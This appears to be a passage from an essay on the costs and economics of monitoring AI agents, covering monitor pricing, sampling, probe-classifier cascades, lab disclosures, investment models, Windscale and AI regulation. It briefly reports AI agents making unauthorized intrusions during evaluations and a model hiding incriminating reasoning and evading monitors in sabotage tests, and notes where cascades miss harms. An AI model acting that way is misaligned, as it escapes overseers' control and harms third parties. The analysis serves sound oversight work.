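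Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of behaviour this serious. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag task with no solution within the permitted area. This planted case for the model itself is a sensible addition, but Anthropic thought of it only after the incidents, and the next gap may involve something other than a badly sealed exercise.

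The bank can compare counts from separate systems to look for gaps without guessing what will go wrong. If its account system recorded 2,000 decisions by the agent yesterday and the detector examined 1,640, someone should find out what happened to the other 360. Perhaps they came through a new app that nobody connected to the detector. The same comparison would reveal a detector that had stopped working, because its count would drop to zero, and it would have shown Equifax how much encrypted traffic was going uninspected. The bank may still decide that examining some activity isn't worth the expense, but it should keep a list of what it has left out and who agreed to it.

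## What monitoring costs and who pays for it

Organisations usually leave some activity unexamined to save money, so they should know what examining it would cost. Suppose the vendor that runs ten million sessions a day has a language model read and grade each session once. At an average of 20,000 tokens per session and $1 per million tokens, this would cost $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. The $1 rate is what Anthropic charged for input to its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 when it released the model in October 2025. Output cost $5 per million tokens, so a 200-token explanation of each grade would add $10,000 a day.

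The other amounts in this table are guesses, meant only to show how the parts compare.

| Cost | Assumption | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | A model reads every session once | 73 million |
| Storage | One year of text, at $20 per terabyte a month | 70,000 |
| Reviewers | 18 hours of alerts a day, at $50 an hour | 330,000 |
| Specialists | Six people who build and repair detectors, at $400,000 each | 2.4 million |
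| Delay | Two days a year when the vendor pauses its service, at $1 million a day | 2 million |

The reviewers cost this little only if two independent checks have already removed most false alerts. With the classifier alone, the reviewers would cost about $30 million.

Storing text costs about a thousandth as much as having a model read it. A vendor that can't afford to have a model read all of its text can therefore usually still store it, where privacy law allows, and search it later. Anthropic could search for intrusions in July 2026 only because it still had the records of its evaluations.

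Reading the bank's 2,000 daily applications would cost $40 a day at the same length and price, far less than one specialist's salary.

Long agent sessions cost more to monitor because each check made while the agent works has to take account of everything that came before. If a monitor checks a 20,000-token session ten times at equal intervals and rereads the whole history each time, it reads 110,000 tokens, which costs 5.5 times as much as reading the session once. Vendors can avoid much of this cost by storing and reusing the computation for text the monitor has already read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) relies on this technique to check answers while a model is still writing them.

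### Reading only a sample

If the vendor reads a random 5% of sessions, its computing bill falls to $3.65 million a year. But a model with a sensitivity of 90% will then flag any given harmful session with a probability of only 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. With ten harmful sessions a day, the chance of flagging at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.9)^10 ≈ 37%

| Share read | Cost a year | Harmful sessions flagged per day, out of 10 | Chance of flagging at least one that day |
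|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.73 million | 0.09 | 9% |
| 5% | $3.65 million | 0.45 | 37% |
| 20% | $14.6 million | 1.8 | 86% |
| 100% | $73 million | 9 | Almost 100% |

Sampling reduces the total cost of monitoring, but each detection still costs about $22,000 in every row. It works well for a fault that keeps recurring, since a 5% sample has a 96% chance of finding at least one example within a week. But the vendor would still miss about 67 of that week's 70 harmful sessions, so sampling works badly when every case is a separate harm.

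Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the evaluations had finished. In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the three intrusions.

Computing cost is a poor explanation for this gap. If the 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic later searched averaged 200,000 tokens each, a model could have read them all for about $28,000 at $1 per million tokens. Even at ten times that price, reading them would have cost under $300,000. Anthropic concedes that its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. The more likely explanation is that nobody at Anthropic was responsible for having the runs read.

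### A cheap screen before an expensive reader

Instead of choosing sessions at random, a vendor can use a cheap detector to choose which ones an expensive detector reads. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement, called a cascade, to a 2001 method for recognising objects in images, in which a cheap first layer rejected most of the candidates. If the first detector costs c₁ per session, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share q of sessions, then

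cost per session = c₁ + q × c₂

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built two cascades to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first cascade, a small classifier read everything at about a third of the cost of a large one and passed about 10% to the large one. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per session, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that because it reads everything.

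They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on the activations of the model it was protecting. The model computes those activations anyway, so c₁ is close to zero. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, which brings the cost to about 0.055, an eighth of what it was.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses that testers found | Test attempts |
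|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation of Anthropic's system, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic based this estimate on 1,000 exchanges from its chatbot, so the figure may not hold for long agent sessions. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added cost of the latest version at roughly 1%, which is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The company also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. At ten million requests a day, users would face 5,000 wrongful refusals instead of 38,000.

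The evidence that the latest version costs less is stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. If it were only as hard to break as the previous cascade, testers would have found an average of 1.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time.

For the vendor with ten million sessions, using a probe to select 5.5% of them for the $1 reader would cost about $4 million a year in computing, slightly more than the 5% random sample. If the probe and the reader each flag 90% of harmful sessions independently, together they would catch an average of 8.1 of the ten harmful sessions each day, compared with 0.45 for the sample. Each detection would cost about $1,400 instead of $22,000.

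*Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reports that Google found similar savings. Google's probe passed about 8% of traffic to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the combination did better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Sending Flash 8% of traffic would normally cost about a twelfth as much as sending it everything, so the inputs it received may have been much shorter than average, or the two figures may come from different tests.

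A serious weakness of cascades is that the expensive monitor checks only what the cheap probe passes on, so it never sees kinds of harm that nobody trained the probe to recognise. Random sampling is a poor way to catch known harms but gives unknown ones some chance of turning up, which is a good reason to pay for both a cascade and random sampling, as OpenAI does. A bank that rents its model depends on the vendor for probes, the cheapest form of monitoring.

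### What companies have disclosed

Monitoring an agent's reasoning and actions costs more than screening chats for a few forbidden subjects. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors, with large differences between kinds of work. Anthropic's research blog had earlier reported a similar figure. Using the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised running costs by about 25%. OpenAI's 20% applies only to the work it monitors, so a company that monitored a quarter of its computing at that rate would see its total rise by 5%.

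*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for this monitoring. The company and its investors therefore pay at first, though they could recover the money later through higher prices. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also monitors customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost", but gives no amount.

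The same spending may also detect less misbehavior in newer models. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and could sometimes evade the company's monitors in sabotage tests. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does.

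Monitoring also takes up companies' staff time. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August 2026 that in early April it had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which covered much more than monitoring. Some researchers left model training for safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year and the move lasted three months, the engineers' salaries came to about $19 million. The delayed features may have cost more, but outsiders can't estimate that.

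The cost of delay is just as hard to estimate. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, partly to allow time to deploy real-time monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI said its new safeguards had come at "great cost". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The lower figure would pay for a year of the cascade in the vendor example.

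No laboratory appears to have published a budget for monitoring. The closest is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that laboratories disclose how they divide their computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development computing between 13 and 20 July, and research led by AI used about 12%. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that 6% to 12% of the company's computing goes to safety monitoring, apparently merging the two figures. The 6% figure covers more than monitoring, and it dates from just before Anthropic discovered its own incidents and expanded its monitoring.

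### How much is worth spending

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb offered a well-known answer in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). A company expects to lose an amount E each year if it spends nothing on security, where E is the probability of a breach multiplied by the damage. Spending z reduces the probability, but each additional pound helps less than the one before. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves with this property. In one of them the expected loss falls exponentially, so the company wants to minimise the remaining loss plus the spending:

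E × e^(−kz) + z

Here k measures how effective the spending is. If kE is greater than 1, the minimum is at z = ln(kE)/k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(kE)/(kE), which never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%. The same limit applies to the other family. The best amount is often much lower than 37%.

The ceiling does not hold for every curve. Kjell Hausken and Jan Willemson each published counterexamples in 2006. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that it holds when each extra pound removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the pound before it.

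Detection systems can easily break that condition, because their stages are worth little separately. Suppose the bank expects to lose £100,000 a year. Logs, a detector and a reviewer cost £20,000 each. All three would prevent 90% of the loss, but any two would prevent none of it. Spending £60,000 to save £90,000 is worthwhile, even though it is 60% of the expected loss. A manager who stopped at 37% could afford only the logs, which would prevent none of the loss on their own.

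The greater difficulty is that the bank does not know E, because staff who cannot explain how the agent fails can estimate neither the probability of a failure nor the damage. Suppose each £100,000 of spending halves the remaining loss, as in Gordon and Loeb's exponential case. The best budget then depends on the estimate as follows:

| Expected loss without monitoring | Best spending a year | Share of expected loss |
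|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | Nothing | 0% |
| £1 million | £280,000 | 28% |
| £10 million | £610,000 | 6% |

In the first row, even the first pound would save only 69p.

Spending too little could cost the bank far more than spending too much. If the bank spends nothing and the true figure is £10 million, it loses about £9.2 million more than it needed to. If it spends £610,000 and the true figure is £100,000, it wastes about £510,000. A bank that gave the three estimates equal weight would use their average, £3.7 million, and spend about £470,000. Uncertainty about the loss is therefore a reason to spend more, but this argument depends on the highest estimate, which probably has the least evidence behind it. A finance director who accepts only documented losses will use the lowest estimate.

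E also excludes losses to anyone other than the organisation that pays for the monitoring. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion by OpenAI's agents, and the consumers whose data attackers took from Equifax had no say in its security budget. In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model to include losses to outsiders and found that a company that considers only its own losses spends less on security than is best for society.

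### Why prevented failures earn no credit

Even an organisation that starts with a sensible budget may find it hard to keep. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, management researchers at MIT, explained why in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), drawing on their studies of improvement programmes in several industries. When a team falls behind, it can work longer hours and skip maintenance and training, or it can improve how it works. Skipping maintenance produces more output this week, but the damage appears months later and looks like a new problem. Managers may then conclude that the staff are lazy and put more pressure on them, which leaves even less time for improvement, a cycle Repenning and Sterman call a capability trap.

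The trap is easy to reproduce with numbers. Suppose five reviewers have 200 hours a week and receive 1,200 alerts, each taking ten minutes, so they just keep up. They then spend 20 hours a week removing the causes of false alerts, which cuts the number of new alerts by 3% each week. At first they can't read everything:

| End of week | New alerts that week | Unread alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 120 |
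| 2 | 1,164 | 204 |
| 4 | 1,095 | 268 |
| 6 | 1,030 | 201 |
| 8 | 970 | 10 |

The backlog disappears in the ninth week, and after that the team has time to spare. But a manager who checks after a month sees 268 unread alerts where there used to be none, and may well cancel the work just as it starts to help.

Anthropic fell into the trap at a much larger scale with its training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and its monitors were flagging faults faster than staff could judge and fix them. In April it froze all changes for about a month to rebuild the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. Anthropic also admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives. The freeze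 was disruptive, but the company would probably not have caught up while new environments kept arriving.

Giving a team credit for prevention requires the same loss estimate as Gordon and Loeb's model. The benefit of the bank's monitoring is the loss it would have had without monitoring minus its actual loss, and the bank can observe only the actual loss. Better detection also tends to make a team's results look worse at first. If the bank recorded two forgeries last year and finds nine this year with a better detector, the recorded number rises even if the true number has halved. Managers should expect this and compare the forgeries found with the results of a random check of the files.

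Practitioners at NIST's workshops said that competition adds to these problems. Rao and colleagues report complaints that companies move fast even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, and that nothing requires them to worry about harm to others. One participant said that developers need customers to support monitoring, because customers have no incentive to pay extra for it. Refusing to pay extra is rational for a customer who cannot tell good monitoring from bad, since both produce a dashboard without alerts. Companies that report incidents also expose themselves to lawsuits and bad publicity, while their competitors learn from the reports without taking those risks.

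Participants also said that qualified people are hard to hire and that existing staff need training. An organisation without enough experts may choose the wrong things to monitor and become overconfident. Rao and colleagues cite similar concerns about federal agencies and about security teams that lack the expertise to recognise an attack on an AI system. More money would not solve this quickly, because organisations compete for the same few specialists.

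If customers won't pay for monitoring voluntarily, a developer can still get the computing it needs by offering them less service or by doing less of its own research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares these two sources of computing for safety research, a related use. Taking computing from research into more capable models gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that taking computing from customers sacrifices less if reaching the frontier would benefit them greatly, but that if the benefit is below a certain threshold, capability research should contribute too. In one baseline case, early safety research using computing taken from customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. These percentages depend on inputs that Gan assumed, so the model is better evidence about which considerations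 matter than about the size of the reduction in risk.

### The filters at Windscale

In the early 1950s Britain paid for an expensive safeguard that many of the people involved thought was a waste of money. It had built two reactors at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast, to make plutonium for atomic bombs. Fans blew air through a large graphite block that held the uranium fuel, and the air left through chimneys about 120 metres tall.

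Neutrons knock the carbon atoms in graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy. The designers understood this effect poorly. In 1952 the graphite released some of the energy without warning, and the temperature rose. Staff then began releasing the energy deliberately from time to time by heating the graphite until the atoms moved back.

The staff started another release in one of the reactors on 7 October 1957. The next morning the thermometers indicated that the graphite was cooling too soon, so they heated it again. But engineers had placed the thermometers where the reactor got hottest in normal operation, and during a release the hottest places were elsewhere. On the afternoon of 10 October workers opened an inspection hole and saw red-hot fuel. The next day they pumped in water and shut off the air, which put out the fire.

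Sir William Penney's official inquiry mainly blamed the second heating. It also found that the instruments were unsuitable for the procedure and that the operators had no detailed manual for it. A later committee under Sir Alexander Fleck found that the organisation had too few experienced staff. NIST's participants describe a similar shortage in AI monitoring.

The chimneys had filters because Sir John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research establishment, had insisted on them. Construction had already begun, so builders had to put them at the top, which was difficult and expensive, and people on the project called them "Cockcroft's Follies". During the fire the filters caught much of the radioactive dust, which made the accident less serious. Popular accounts put the share at 95%, but that figure does not cover everything that escaped. Much of the radioactive iodine went through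 as vapour, and the authorities had to stop milk sales from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. In 2007 John Garland and Richard Wakeford estimated that about 1,800 terabecquerels of iodine-131 had escaped, more than twice an early estimate.

Better thermometers would have cost far less than the filters, but placing them required knowing where the graphite would get hot. The filters worked without that knowledge. An organisation that doesn't understand its system well enough to place its detectors may therefore get more from general protection, such as limits on what an agent can spend or which systems it can reach. The case does not prove that every expensive precaution is worthwhile, because people forget the precautions that were never needed.

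### Duties that force spending

Legislators can require monitoring that organisations would not choose to fund. The EU's AI Act does this mainly for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess a person's creditworthiness but not those that only detect financial fraud. The bank's agent may count as high-risk because it uses credit histories, while a tool that only looked for forged payslips might not.

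| Rule | Who must act | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign trained overseers, monitor use, keep logs for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Assess risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | August 2025 |
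| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | In practice, with Articles 14 and 26 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | In practice, with Articles 14 and 26 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Test and monitor "high-impact" AI, and stop using it if it does not comply | April 2026 |
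| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |

The two dates for high-risk systems come from an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. The earlier date, 2 December, applies to systems used in listed areas such as credit, and the later, 2 August, applies to AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery. Articles 72 and 73 have little effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

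In 2011, American bank supervisors issued guidance, SR 11-7, that covered models whose workings a bank cannot see. It told banks to ask vendors for evidence of testing, to check a purchased model against their own results, and to plan for the vendor withdrawing it. Banks had to do this even if the vendor kept the model's details secret. The guidance predates language models, so a bank should ask its supervisor how it, or any replacement, applies to an AI agent.

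The bank may not know what a failure of its agent would cost, but it can look up the maximum fine for failing to monitor, which partly makes up for the missing estimate. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking these duties, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, less than the vendor in the earlier example would pay to read 5% of its sessions. Fear of bad publicity probably affects a large developer's monitoring budget more than a fine of that size.

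The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market. They may therefore not cover the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, though other OpenAI models were also involved.

SB 53 goes further in one respect, by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But most of its definitions of a critical incident require death or injury. Another definition covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. A break-in that injured nobody during a hacking test may fall outside all of these definitions.

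A duty to report can discourage monitoring. The 15-day reporting periods in Article 73 and SB 53 begin when a company learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't monitor has less to report. This makes the monitoring duties in Articles 26 and 72 more important than they may seem.

### Do these duties buy only paperwork?

Critics argue that legal duties make organisations produce documents rather than detect failures. One participant in NIST's workshops called compliance "incredibly burdensome" and said that months can pass before an organisation approves even a study exempt from the usual review of research on people. Another asked why anyone should trust companies to monitor their own compliance when so many have failed to comply. At Buncefield, too, auditors checked that safety systems existed but not whether they worked. Paperwork can do harm when specialists are scarce, because the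 engineer who writes the monitoring plan is often the one who would otherwise be repairing the detector.

Supporters reply that a legal duty to monitor would stop companies that skip monitoring from undercutting those that pay for it. Required documents also let outsiders check a company's monitoring. A regulator who has the company's monitoring plan can ask why it leaves out evaluations, and logs that the law requires a bank to keep may later help outsiders find a failure that nobody noticed at the time. Storing logs is cheap, which strengthens the case for requiring them.

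The reply is convincing for duties that a company can meet only by monitoring. A bank can meet a requirement to have a monitoring plan by hiring a consultant to write one. A requirement to test its detector on 300 varied forgeries a year, made by people outside the monitoring team, and report how many it missed would be much harder to meet. The rules in the table mostly let the company or agency choose its own measures. That suits a field where best practice is unsettled, but it also makes it easy to choose flattering ones. Supervisors could start by asking for two easily understood figures, the share of the agent's activity that the detectors examined and the share of planted failures that they caught.
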